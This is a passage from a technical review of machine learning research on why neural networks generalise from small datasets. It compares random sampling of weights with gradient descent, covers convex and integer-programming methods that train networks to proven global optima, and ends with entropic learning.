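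Peleg and Hein also started SGD from 500 networks that Guess and Check had found, which already fitted all the training images. Further training raised their average test accuracy from 82.5 to 95 per cent. On this task, then, SGD moved from typical fitting networks to ones that generalise much better but take up little of the space of fitting weights. Peleg and Hein found the same advantage for SGD with 4 and 32 images, and with harder pairs such as the digits 3 and 5.

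### The dispute over normalising the loss

Once a ReLU network has fitted its training data, its loss is a poor basis for comparison, because scaling up any layer lowers the loss without changing the predicted classes. Chiang and colleagues therefore computed the loss after dividing the network's output by the product of its layers' norms (a layer's norm is the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

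Peleg and Hein accept this for networks of the same size but not for networks of different widths. They prefer to divide the output by its Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which it can change with the input. The result is a lower bound on the distance from the input to the decision boundary. For example, if the output is 3 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the input is at least 1.5 units from the boundary.

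The product of norms is never smaller than the Lipschitz constant, and the gap tends to grow with width. A layer that passes k values through unchanged has a norm of √k, which is 2 for 4 units and 10 for 100 units, although both layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Dividing by the norm therefore makes the wider layer's margin look five times smaller than the narrower one's. A wide network would then need a larger true margin than a narrow one to fall in the same loss bin, which can make width look more helpful than it is. When Peleg and Hein grouped sampled networks by Chiang and colleagues' version of the loss, accuracy within a bin rose with width, but it fell when they used their own version.

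Computing a network's Lipschitz constant exactly is difficult, so they estimated it from the steepest slope at any training or test image, which can give too low a value. They therefore based their main conclusions on the average test accuracy of all the networks that fit the training data, which needs no normalisation.

The volume hypothesis concerns the typical network that fits the training data, so averages are also closer to what it describes. Selecting the few sampled networks with a low normalised loss does by hand part of what SGD does automatically. Chiang and colleagues' result is therefore evidence that low-loss networks generalise well however researchers find them, but it does not show that SGD is unnecessary for finding them. Low normalised loss also does not explain all of SGD's advantage. After one epoch from Kaiming initialisation, networks trained with SGD had normalised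 losses similar to those of the sampled networks, but higher test accuracy within the same bin.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein varied LeNet's width so that it had between 269 and 43,746 parameters for the digit tasks. Even the narrowest version could fit the small training sets, so all the networks were over-parameterised. For each width and training-set size, they used each method to collect 100 networks that fit the training data, and repeated this for four training sets.

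SGD's test accuracy rose with width on every task, and its margins grew. The accuracy of Guess and Check hardly changed, apart from a small gain on CIFAR10 up to a third of the full width. The probability that a random network fitted the data also hardly changed. A fully connected network and a small ResNet gave similar results. Extra width therefore did not make the typical fitting network worse, but it improved predictions only with SGD. This is strong evidence that implicit regularisation explains why wide networks do well on small datasets, although the tasks had only two classes.

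To vary depth, Peleg and Hein started with a LeNet of a third of the full width, which had five layers and 4,753 parameters, and repeatedly removed the largest layer until two layers and 198 parameters remained. Guess and Check consistently did worse in the deeper networks. SGD did about as well in deeper networks when telling 0 from 7, but it also did worse on CIFAR10 and when telling 3 from 5. Random deep networks were also less likely to fit the training data.

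Because the two methods deteriorated together, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture and call it classical overfitting. They do not claim that depth is always harmful, since deep networks generalise well with enough data. Adding layers also added parameters in their experiment, but adding as many by widening the network did no harm, so the number of parameters is an unlikely cause.

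### Good weights that training misses

In the width experiment, the narrowest networks did worst under SGD. Peleg and Hein trained such a network on 400 images instead of a few dozen to check whether it was too small to represent a good solution. It fitted all 400 and generalised well. So a good setting of its 269 parameters exists, but SGD does not find it from only a few examples.

This result gives some support to the local-optima account, because it shows that gradient descent can miss a much better solution in a small network. However, Peleg and Hein built their larger training sets by adding images to the smaller ones. If the 400 images included the few dozen, both the good weights and the weights that SGD finds on the small set fit that set perfectly, so guaranteeing a global minimum would not help to choose between them. As with the networks that Fan and colleagues trained on all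 of MNIST, the better weights were found using labels that the small set does not contain.

Implicit regularisation fits the result more easily. SGD's bias towards some of the solutions that fit the training data helps more in a wide LeNet than in a narrow one. Peleg and Hein leave open whether a new optimiser could have a useful bias in narrow networks too, which would make large networks less necessary.

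### Beyond a few dozen examples

Researchers can estimate the volume of weights that fit a larger training set without drawing random weights until some fit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, adapted methods from molecular simulation, treating each weight as an atom's position and the training loss as energy. Entropy is then the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training loss and test performance. At each level of training loss, they compared the test performance with the highest entropy to the average test performance of networks trained by SGD.

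The typical networks matched or beat SGD on all four tasks. The smallest task was classifying 40 points on two spirals with a 116-parameter network. The others included recognising digits from 250 training images with 362 parameters, and predicting house prices from 730 examples with 6,661 parameters. These results favour the volume hypothesis, but the advantage of typical networks shrank as the networks got wider. On a regression task with 250 training points and two hidden layers, the advantage was clear with 30 units per layer and gone with 1,000. On that task, the typical networks were compared with Adam because SGD did much worse.

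Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, propose that the conflict with Peleg and Hein comes from the size of the training set. Their networks had almost 76,000 weights or more, each restricted to −1 or 1, so volume could be measured by counting networks. The Wang–Landau algorithm took a random walk through the weights, flipping a few at a time, and kept a running estimate of how many networks had each combination of training and test accuracy. Each visit to a combination raised its estimate and made the walk less likely to return, so the walk moved from common combinations towards rare ones, including those with perfect training accuracy. The longest run took 645 hours.

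Almost all the weight settings that fit the training data perfectly had close to the same test accuracy, so random sampling from them would almost always produce it. The table compares this accuracy with that of full-batch gradient descent, adapted to binary weights, for the smallest of three networks. Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST but shows clothing, and both tasks have ten classes.

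| Task | Training examples | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

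The gap narrowed with more data in most comparisons. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, while the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The last column makes the trend less certain. A gap in points tends to narrow as both methods approach 100 per cent, and on MNIST the error rate of random sampling rose from 1.7 to 2.2 times that of gradient descent. The gap narrowed by both measures only on Fashion-MNIST. At 30 examples, though, gradient descent was clearly ahead, by at least 21 points on both tasks with all three networks.

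Training set size cannot fully explain the conflict. Typical networks beat SGD in Yang and colleagues' digit task with 250 examples, but lost to gradient descent by 16.6 points in Pakman and colleagues' with 300. The network had 362 parameters in the first task and about 76,000 in the second. Yang and colleagues also found that gradient descent improves relative to the typical network as networks get wider, which suggests that this difference matters.

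Pakman and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent was more accurate than the mini-batch version in 16 of 18 comparisons, so gradient descent's lead over sampling does not depend on mini-batch noise. Unlike Peleg and Hein, they found that width helped sampling, by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of six comparisons. Adding a layer helped sampling in three cases and harmed it in three.

### What theory proves about width and depth

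*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, where gradient descent from small weights tends to find low-rank solutions. The task is again to recover a hidden low-rank matrix from a few measurements. The Guess and Check method draws the factors at random until their product matches the measurements closely enough.

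They proved that sampling gets worse as the factors get wider, until it does no better than drawing the weights once and ignoring the data. For example, suppose a 2 × 2 table has 1 and 2 in the top row, 2 at the bottom left and a missing entry at the bottom right. If the factors have a width of 1, the table has rank 1 and the missing entry must be 4. With a width of k, each entry is a sum of k random terms. As k grows, the four entries become independent, so discarding every table that disagrees with the known entries leaves the missing entry as random as before.

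Earlier work had proved that gradient descent from very small random weights can recover the matrix at any width, if there are two factors, no activation function and suitable measurements. Combined with the theorem of Alexander and colleagues, this gives what they believe is the first proven case in which sampling generalises worse than gradient descent. Their theorem also covers activation functions whose output changes sign when the input does, such as tanh, but not ReLU.

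Depth, unlike width, improves the results of random sampling. Alexander and colleagues proved that the probability that sampling gives a poor result falls at least as fast as 1/d, where d is the number of matrices multiplied together. A product of many random matrices is usually close to rank 1, because the direction that the matrices stretch most comes to dominate. If each matrix stretched one direction twice as much as another, ten matrices would stretch it 1,024 times as much. The theorem assumes that the hidden matrix also has rank 1, that there is no activation function and that the random product is rescaled to a fixed size. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, sampling approached the accuracy of gradient descent as depth rose to ten, but fell to chance level as width increased.

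Peleg and Hein's results on depth probably differ from the theorem's because the tasks differ. Extra factors push a random product towards rank 1, which is the right kind of simplicity for the theorem's task, but the functions favoured by a deep random LeNet need not suit telling a 3 from a 5. The rescaling in the theorem is unlikely to be the cause, since the scale of a layer does not affect which class a ReLU network predicts. Alexander and colleagues point out that Peleg and Hein's finding conflicts with extensive evidence that deep networks generalise better than shallow ones, and suggest that other features of the experiment may have influenced it.

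As width increased, sampling fell to chance level in the factorisation but stayed at about 83 per cent accuracy in LeNet. In the factorisation, the test measurements do not overlap with the training measurements. A new image of a 7, by contrast, resembles the training images of a 7, and even a random network tends to give similar images similar outputs.

### Why a random network can generalise

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, explain the success of sampling with a counting argument. They assume that a small "teacher" network would label every example correctly. Let p be the probability that one random draw of the large network computes the same function as the teacher. Guess and Check stops when it draws such a network, if not before, so on average it tries at most 1/p networks. A network with an error rate of at least ε passes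 a check on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). Among about 1/p networks, a bad one is therefore unlikely to pass once n is well above log(1/p)/ε. The exact result is that the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > (log(1/p) + 3 log(2/δ))/ε.

The probability p can be much larger than the probability of drawing one particular weight setting, because many settings compute the same function. Suppose that every weight is −1, 0 or 1, there are ten features, and the networks have one hidden layer and no bias terms. The teacher has 2 hidden units, and the large network has 100 hidden units and 1,100 weights. A draw matches the teacher if two of its hidden units have the same incoming and output weights as the teacher's units and the other 98 have output weights of zero. This fixes 120 weights, and the other 980 can take any value. So p is at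 least 3⁻¹²⁰, while the probability of drawing one particular setting is 3⁻¹¹⁰⁰.

For an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent probability, the formula requires about 1,430 examples, whereas a standard bound that counts every setting of all 1,100 weights requires about 12,100. The requirement still grows with width, because every spare unit needs an output weight of zero, and it reaches about 11,300 examples with 1,000 hidden units. For a training set of fixed size, the guarantee therefore disappears as the network widens, so it does not contradict Alexander and colleagues' theorem. Sampling also remains impractical, because it would take 3¹²⁰ draws, or about 10⁵⁷.

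Pakman and colleagues conclude from such arguments that the volume hypothesis follows from a bias towards simple functions. Random weights tend to compute simple functions whatever the target, so volume helps generalisation when the target is simple in the same way.

If weights can take any value in a range, a random draw has zero probability of copying the teacher exactly. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) therefore allows each copied weight to vary within a small interval. Suppose a ReLU network with w units in each of d layers explains the data, and we sample a larger one with W units in each of D layers. In each layer, w units imitate the small network. The remaining units receive only weak signals from those w units and have strongly negative biases, so they output zero.

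The spare units output zero, so the weights leading out of them can take any value. For w = 10 and W = 100, a layer between two hidden layers has 10,000 weights, of which about 100 must be close to the small network's weights, 900 must be close to zero, and 9,000 are free. About wW weights are therefore restricted per layer, or wWD in total, excluding biases.

Madhow and Wang then compare two volumes. The volume of networks that fit the data is at least that of these imitations. The volume of networks that fit the data but have an error rate above t is, on average, at most e^(−tn) times the volume of all networks. If each restricted weight can vary over a fraction 1/q of its range, bad networks make up at most about q^(wWD)·e^(−tn) of those that fit. This becomes small once t exceeds wWD·log(q)/n. Errors in the copied weights can grow at every layer of the small network, so the intervals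 may have to shrink exponentially with d, which makes log q proportional to d. The error rate of a random fitting network is then at most of the order of

wdWD/n,

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here an error means a prediction that is off by more than a chosen tolerance.

With w = 10, d = 3, W = 100 and D = 5, the numerator is 15,000. An error rate is never above 1, so the bound gives no information until there are more than about 15,000 examples, and guaranteeing an error rate of 10 per cent takes about 150,000. With the omitted factors included, the numerator rises to about 287,000 times a further constant for ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights in the same range and a tolerance of 0.1. Even for a single hidden layer of 10 units and a small network of 2, it is about 500 times that constant, so 50 examples are far too few for the bound to be informative. Sampling may still work on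 small datasets, since the bound is only an upper limit, but the bound gives no reason to expect it to.

Madhow and Wang describe their learning rule as unrealistic and use it to isolate the contribution of the architecture. Their theorem also covers wrong labels, which matter more when data are scarce. If m of the n labels are wrong and the sampled network must fit them all, the bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n, provided the network is wide enough to memorise the wrong labels. With W = 100, d = 3 and 1 per cent of the labels wrong, the wrong labels add 3 to the bound, however many examples there are.

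## Training networks to a proven global optimum

Guess and Check avoids gradient descent by accepting any network that fits the training data. A solver can also avoid it, by minimising a stated objective, such as the training loss plus a weight penalty, and proving that no lower value exists. Any remaining errors then cannot be due to local minima, so this directly tests the local-optima explanation.

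Researchers can train only small or simplified networks to a proven global optimum. Some rewrite the training problem as a convex one, while others restrict each weight to a few whole numbers and search through the combinations.

### A convex program for two-layer networks

*Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, the 2020 paper on which Ergen and Pilanci's later work builds, covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Suppose hidden unit j has incoming weights uⱼ and output weight αⱼ. Ordinary training with weight decay minimises

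½ Σᵢ (Σⱼ αⱼ·max(0, xᵢ·uⱼ) − yᵢ)² + (β/2) Σⱼ (‖uⱼ‖² + αⱼ²),

where β sets the strength of the weight decay. This problem is non-convex because αⱼ multiplies uⱼ, and because each unit switches on or off as its weights change.

The product of α and u is the easier obstacle to remove. When a unit is on, it adds αu·x to the output, so only the vector v = αu matters. Weight decay favours the split of v into α and u that minimises ½(‖u‖² + α²). If v is the number 4, the split 4 × 1 gives ½(16 + 1) = 8.5 and the split 2 × 2 gives ½(4 + 4) = 4. The minimum is always ‖v‖, the length of v, so weight decay is equivalent to a penalty of β‖v‖.

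Pilanci and Ergen deal with the switching by listing the on/off patterns that the data allow. A pattern records which training examples switch a unit on. For example, in a network without bias terms, a unit with weights (u₁, u₂) computes u₁, u₂ and u₁ + u₂ for the training examples (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It cannot be on for the first two examples and off for the third, because the sum of two positive numbers is positive. Similarly, it cannot be off for the first two and on for the third. The other six of the eight combinations are possible.

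Any three points give six patterns if no two lie on the same line through the origin. Each example divides the plane of possible weights along a line, and three lines through the origin cut a plane into six sectors. For n examples in general position (without coincidences of this kind) and d features, where d is at most n, the number of patterns is

P = 2 Σₖ C(n − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1,

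where C(n − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. For three points in the plane this is 2 × (1 + 2) = 6.

Within one pattern, a unit's output on the training data is a linear function of v. The convex program therefore gives pattern i two weight vectors of its own, vᵢ for a unit with a positive output weight and wᵢ for a unit with a negative one. Let X hold the training inputs in its rows, and let Dᵢ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each example that pattern i has on and a 0 for each that it has off. The program minimises

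½‖Σᵢ DᵢX(vᵢ − wᵢ) − y‖² + β Σᵢ (‖vᵢ‖ + ‖wᵢ‖)

subject to

(2Dᵢ − I)Xvᵢ ≥ 0 and (2Dᵢ − I)Xwᵢ ≥ 0 for every pattern i.

The constraints force each vector to produce its own pattern, with x·vᵢ at least zero for the examples that are on and at most zero for those that are off. The constraints are linear and the objective is convex, so the problem is convex. One vector per pattern and sign is enough, because two units that share both can be merged by adding their vectors, which leaves the training predictions unchanged and cannot increase the penalty. The three-point example needs 24 variables and 36 constraints.

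A solver can also compute a lower bound on the minimum from a companion problem, the dual. When the solution's objective value equals this bound, the solution is a proven global optimum. Each non-zero vector v then becomes a hidden unit with incoming weights v/√‖v‖ and output weight √‖v‖ (negative for the wᵢ). For v = 4, this gives the 2 × 2 split.

Pilanci and Ergen proved that the convex program has the same minimum as the ordinary training problem if the network has at least m* hidden units, where m* is the number of non-zero vectors in the program's solution and need not exceed n + 1. For 50 examples with ten features, 51 units are always enough. A network of that width can be trained by solving a convex problem, but it is not small, with 561 weights. The theorem does not cover networks narrower than m*, which are the most likely to get stuck in local optima.

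As β shrinks towards zero, the program's solution approaches the network with the smallest weights among those that fit the data exactly. The program therefore selects the smallest solution explicitly, by a particular measure of size, whereas gradient descent in linear regression selects a smallest solution implicitly.

### Sampling the patterns

The number of patterns limits the method. Fifty examples allow only 100 patterns with two features but about 5.2 billion with ten. Ignoring constant factors, the solver needs at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations for 50 examples with two features and 9 × 10²⁶ with ten. For a fixed number of features, the number of operations grows only polynomially with the number of examples.

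*Fast Convex Optimization for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Mishkin, Sahiner and Pilanci, 2022) samples patterns by drawing random vectors from a normal distribution, recording which examples each vector switches on, and discarding duplicates. The sampled problem is guaranteed to have the same minimum as the ordinary problem if the sample contains every pattern that an optimal network uses and the network is wide enough. A sample of 2,500 patterns out of 5.2 billion covers about one in two million, and nobody knows in advance which ones the best network needs. The proof of optimality therefore applies only to the sampled problem, and gradient descent may find a better network because its units can take any pattern.

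### Where gradient descent gets stuck

Pilanci and Ergen's clearest demonstration uses five examples with a single feature. The inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, with labels 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1. With a bias term there are only ten activation patterns, so the solver can use them all. They ran SGD from ten random starts with 8, 15 and 50 hidden units. At the smallest width SGD got stuck above the minimum, and more runs reached it as the network widened. In a two-dimensional problem with one negative example placed close to positive ones, all the SGD runs got stuck. These tests measure only the training objective, so they show that bad minima exist but not that they cause overfitting.

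Pilanci and Ergen also measured test accuracy in an experiment with 106 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, each with 100 features. They tested only one network width, 12 hidden units. By their formula, this dataset could have up to about 8 × 10³¹ patterns, so they solved three sampled versions of the program instead of the full one.

| Method | Source of the patterns | Final objective | Test accuracy | Time |
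|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Unrestricted | 0.0042 | 62.75% | 625 s |
| Convex, version 1 | The trained network, plus random patterns | 0.0022 | 66.80% | 108 s |
| Convex, version 2 | The network's starting weights | 0.0032 | 60.15% | 6 s |
| Convex, version 3 | The starting weights, plus altered copies | 0.0032 | 60.20% | 12 s |

All three convex versions reached a lower objective than gradient descent, but two predicted worse. The best one started from patterns that gradient descent had found. Lowering the objective therefore did not reliably improve predictions, and the choice of patterns mattered more than the 0.001 difference between gradient descent and the weaker convex versions.

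Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) describe another weakness of the comparison in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*. The program gives each pattern both a positive and a negative vector, so reusing the patterns of a 12-unit network allows up to 24 units. Any improvement may then come from the extra units rather than the global optimum.

Mishkin and colleagues provide better evidence that local minima can harm predictions. They generated 250 training examples with 50 features each and labelled them with a random 100-unit network, so a perfect fit existed. Of ten SGD runs, one diverged and four ended at local minima that misclassified some training examples. Those four runs underfit the data and had lower test accuracy than the convex model, which classified every training example correctly in all ten of its runs.

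### Results on the UCI datasets

Mishkin and colleagues ran much larger comparisons on datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection that includes many small tables of measurements. They chose the penalty strength and other settings by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and tests on each part in turn. The comparison methods were random forests, which average many decision trees, and support vector machines (SVMs), which fit a maximum-margin boundary. An SVM can use the original features (a linear SVM) or a Gaussian kernel.

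They also trained ordinary two-layer networks with Adam and SGD, with as many hidden units as the convex solution. The table counts the datasets on which the convex ReLU network, trained with 2,500 sampled patterns, had the higher test accuracy.

| Rival | Datasets | Convex network better | Equal | Convex network worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 38 | 21 | 4 | 13 |
| Linear SVM | 38 | 27 | 2 | 9 |
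| SVM with Gaussian kernel | 38 | 20 | 5 | 13 |
| ReLU network, Adam | 20 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| ReLU network, SGD | 20 | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The first three rows favour the convex network because Mishkin and colleagues reported its best test accuracy from five restarts, while the forests and SVMs had no such advantage. The starting point does not affect the minimum of a convex problem, so the restarts presumably differ mainly in the random patterns they draw. If their accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five is on average about 2.3 points above a typical one.

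Some of the test sets are also tiny. On SPECTF, a set of heart scans, the accuracies of 87.5, 75.0 and 68.8 per cent are consistent with 14, 12 and 11 correct answers out of 16. The 87.5 per cent came from a second convex model, in which fixed random vectors determine when each unit is on.

These three comparisons also cannot test the local-optima account, because an SVM solves a convex problem too and a forest does not use gradient descent. They do show that a two-layer network can compete with standard methods on small tabular datasets, at least with a favourable choice of restart.

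The relevant comparisons are with Adam and SGD, where the researchers reported each method's median accuracy over five restarts. The results were close to even. The convex network did better on the hill-valley dataset (65.3 per cent, against 62.8 for Adam and 55.4 for SGD) but worse on the car-evaluation dataset (87.8 per cent, against 94.8 for Adam and 90.1 for SGD). Its main advantage was reliability. On a dataset of fetal heart recordings, Adam's median accuracy was only 36.5 per cent, while SGD reached 88.9 and the convex network 89.9. Failures like Adam's are a real drawback of non-convex training, but trying a second optimiser would have revealed this one.

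### Newer convex formulations

Prakhya, Birdal and Yurtsever (2024), in *Convex Formulations for Training Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, avoid listing activation patterns. They write each hidden unit's inputs across the training examples as Xu = a − b, where a and b are nonnegative and never both positive for the same example. The network's output and weight penalty then depend only on products of two numbers, such as an entry of a times an output weight. They collect each unit's products in a matrix and sum these matrices over all units. The objective is a convex function of the sum, whose dimensions do not depend on the number of hidden units.

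Their program is convex, so it has no bad local minima, and it matches the ordinary training problem exactly once the network is wide enough. But solving it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. The hard part is requiring the matrix to be built from vectors with no negative entries in a and b. Prakhya and colleagues relax this requirement to get a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem that solvers can handle at small sizes. Its minimum is a lower bound on the best possible training objective.

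A lower bound on the global minimum limits how far above it an SGD solution can be. On 60 points arranged in spirals, with a penalty of 0.1, the lower bound was 16.24. The best of five SGD runs reached 16.64 with only five hidden units, so it was at most 2.5 per cent above the global minimum. With a penalty of 0.01, SGD reached 15.16 with 300 units, but the bound was 11.66. That 30 per cent gap could be due to SGD missing the global minimum, to a loose bound or to both.

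Prakhya and colleagues turned the relaxed solution into a usable network with a non-convex rounding step that has no guarantee, so the network they tested is not a proven optimum. They trained on half of each dataset. The table gives test accuracy with a penalty of 0.01, and the solver times are for the version without a bias term.

| Dataset | Training examples | SGD, 300 units | Neural tangent kernel | Convex relaxation | Relaxation with bias | Solver time |
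|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 75 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 100% | 3 minutes |
| Ionosphere | 175 | 88.0% | 89.7% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 2.3 hours |
| Pima diabetes | 383 | 55.7% | 62.0% | 62.5% | 70.3% | 3.8 hours |
| Bank notes | 685 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 76.7% | 98.0% | 28 hours |
| MNIST, 20 features | 1,000 | 79.6% | 87.6% | 77.8% | 76.0% | 43 hours |

The relaxation did best on the smaller datasets and worse than SGD on the larger ones. Its lead on the diabetes data is less impressive because always predicting "no diabetes" would be right for 65 per cent of the 768 patients. The researchers also chose the decision threshold that gave the highest test accuracy, so the figures are optimistic.

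Yin and Lesage-Landry use a convex program to improve a network already trained by gradient descent. They fix its on/off patterns, the signs of its output weights and its number of hidden units, then solve for the best weights under those constraints. The original network satisfies the constraints, so the new network's objective value cannot be higher than the original's. Any improvement is due to the solver, not to extra units.

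Their main objective penalises an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how much small changes in the input can change the prediction. They tested networks with 100 hidden units on regression tasks, using both clean inputs and inputs altered to cause large errors. The re-solved networks had the lowest median error at every level of alteration on some datasets, such as one on computer hardware, but not on others. A lower objective therefore again helped only some of the time.

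*Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to spiking networks, whose units communicate through on/off pulses over time. As with ReLU networks, a convex program chooses the output weights over a sampled list of patterns. The exact solution fitted the training data in most settings, but test accuracy depended on where the patterns came from. The best version beat a standard gradient method on an addition task and matched it on handwritten digits. On addition in base 3 and base 5, it did worse than a simpler method that keeps the hidden part of the network fixed and trains only the output weights.

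### Integer programming with discrete weights

Another way to get a proven optimum is to restrict the weights to a few whole numbers. Training then becomes a search over a finite but enormous set of networks. In a binarised network, every hidden unit outputs −1 or 1, and every weight is −1, 1 or sometimes 0. Engineers use such networks on low-power devices.

Training can be written as a mixed-integer program with one variable for each weight and one on/off variable for each hidden unit on each training example. Linear constraints require a unit's weighted input to be at least zero when its on/off variable is 1 and below zero when it is 0, and require the network's outputs to match the labels. The solver splits the problem into cases, such as a particular weight being −1, 0 or 1, and calculates a bound on the best result possible in each. It discards any case whose bound is worse than a solution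 it already has, and when no cases remain, it has proved that its best solution is optimal. If it runs out of time, the difference between the best solution and the best bound, called the optimality gap, shows how much improvement might still be possible.

Toro Icarte, Illanes and colleagues (2019), in *Training Binarized Neural Networks using MIP and CP*, used this approach on 1 to 10 MNIST images per digit (10 to 100 in total). Their networks had 784 inputs, ten outputs and up to two hidden layers of 16 units. With two hidden layers and 100 images, the program had 12,960 weight variables and 3,200 on/off variables before they fixed the weights of pixels that never change. Each run was limited to two hours on one processor thread.

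The training method requires the network to give exactly the right outputs for every training image, and then optimises a secondary objective. One version minimises the number of non-zero weights. The other maximises the sum of the units' margins, where a unit's margin is the smallest absolute value of its weighted input on any training example.

Minimising the number of non-zero weights and maximising the margin can lead to different networks. Suppose a single unit must output 1 for the input (3, 1) and −1 for (−1, −2). The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all work. The first two each have one non-zero weight and a margin of 1, while (1, 1) has two non-zero weights and a margin of 3. For the new input (1, −2), the weights (1, 0) give an output of 1, while (1, 1) give −1.

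The integer program alone rarely fitted the data when there were hidden layers. Constraint programming, another kind of exhaustive search, was much better at finding weights that fit, but worse at optimising the secondary objective. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore used constraint programming to find a first fit and the integer program to improve it. Their most successful hybrid kept every unit's on/off state from the first fit and searched only over the weights. This is faster but can exclude the best network. The table shows how many of 200 training problems with hidden layers each method fitted exactly.

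| Method | Problems fitted, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, weights −1 and 1 | 15.2 |
| Gradient descent, weights −1, 0 and 1 | 51 |
| Integer program, largest margins | 19 |
| Integer program, fewest weights | 26 |
| Constraint programming, no secondary objective | 153 |

The figures for gradient descent are averages over five starts. Neither version of it fitted any training set of 70 or more images.

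With two hidden layers and 100 training images, the hybrid that maximised margins got all ten outputs right for up to 5,612 of 10,000 test images, compared with at most 1,563 for gradient descent. Random weights would do so for about ten images. Gradient descent used the best of four learning rates on each problem, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the gap. Both methods would probably score higher on the usual measure, which considers only the largest output.

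Gradient descent did not fit the training data in this comparison, so the gap of about 4,000 images reflects underfitting. This underfitting may be specific to binarised networks. A function that jumps between −1 and 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the training method uses an artificial slope instead and keeps a second, continuous copy of the weights. Ordinary networks of moderate width fit 100 images easily, so this result is weak evidence that local minima cause ordinary networks' errors on small datasets.

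Networks without hidden layers had test results as good as or better than those with them, except when the max-margin hybrids had only ten training images. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that the training sets may be too small to justify hidden layers, or that the solutions for deeper networks are far from optimal. On larger training sets the solvers ran out of time, and gradient descent was the better choice.

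### Combining a solver with gradient descent

*A Solver + Gradient Descent Training Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) introduces GDSolver, which uses integer programming for the last layer only. Gradient descent trains the whole network until the validation loss stops falling. An integer program then searches a limited region around the last layer's weights, and gradient descent resumes from the result. The size of the earlier layers does not affect the solver, so the method works on much larger networks than full integer programming can handle.

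Earlier formulations, including that of Toro Icarte and colleagues, require a perfect fit, which the GDSolver paper considers likely to cause overfitting. For classification, GDSolver instead maximises the number of training examples it classifies correctly. For regression, it looks for weights that do at least as well as the current ones on every training example.

On regression tasks, GDSolver's average squared error was 31.5 per cent lower than that of competing gradient methods, and it took 48 per cent less time. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it reached the highest accuracy with half the training data that the gradient methods needed to match it.

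The paper interprets these gains as escapes from local minima, but it takes a flat validation loss as the sign of a local minimum. Validation loss can also flatten because training is slow or because the network has started to overfit. With the earlier layers fixed and no activation function on the output, fitting the last layer by squared loss is linear regression, which has no bad local minima. Some of GDSolver's gain may therefore come from reaching a solution that gradient descent would also have reached, but more slowly.

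### The optimum or the secondary objective

In Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, every network that satisfies the constraints fits the training data perfectly, so only the secondary objective distinguishes them. In pairs of networks that fitted the same training set, the one with larger margins generalised better over 85 per cent of the time, and the one with fewer non-zero weights did so over 79 per cent of the time.

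Good results did not require a proven optimum. Within the time limit, the integer program proved optimality in 68 of 300 problems when minimising the number of weights and in only 15 when maximising margins. The hybrid that performed best on test images fixed the on/off states, which removed any guarantee of optimality. It also did much better than constraint programming, which could fit the data but found smaller margins.

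These results suggest that, among networks that fit the training data, the gain comes from the secondary objective. They are not conclusive, because the researchers did not use gradient descent to maximise the same margins or report test accuracy for the networks that constraint programming fitted without a secondary objective. The second comparison would show whether finding an exact fit helps by itself.

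Mishkin and colleagues' convex program allows a cleaner test because it reaches a global minimum of the sampled problem at every penalty strength, so differences in test accuracy between strengths come from the objective. When they varied the strength on ten UCI datasets, test accuracy on several of them first rose and then fell as the penalty grew.

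## Entropic learning, a compact method built for few examples

Instead of training a network to a proven optimum, Illia Horenko and colleagues replace it with a much smaller model that sorts examples into clusters and learns which features matter, an approach they call entropic learning. In *On a scalable entropic breaching of the overfitting barrier in machine learning*, Horenko argues that common methods face an "overfitting barrier", a minimum number of examples per feature below which they can only guess, and that entropic learning does not face it.

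### One objective for clusters, features and labels

The model is called eSPA, short for entropy-optimal Scalable Probabilistic Approximation. It has four parts:

- the centre of each of K clusters, with one coordinate per feature
- the cluster to which each training example belongs
- a weight Wⱼ for each feature j, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1
- the probability of each class within each cluster.

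In a faster version called eSPA+, which *Entropic perspective on AI resilience, data-minimal learning and optimal control* (2023) sets out, each example belongs to exactly one cluster. For T examples with known classes, training minimises

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ Wⱼ(xⱼₜ − sⱼₜ)² + ε Σⱼ Wⱼ log Wⱼ − (δ/T) Σₜ log pₜ.

Here xⱼₜ is the value of feature j for example t, sⱼₜ is the matching coordinate of the centre of the example's cluster, and pₜ is the probability of the example's correct class in that cluster.

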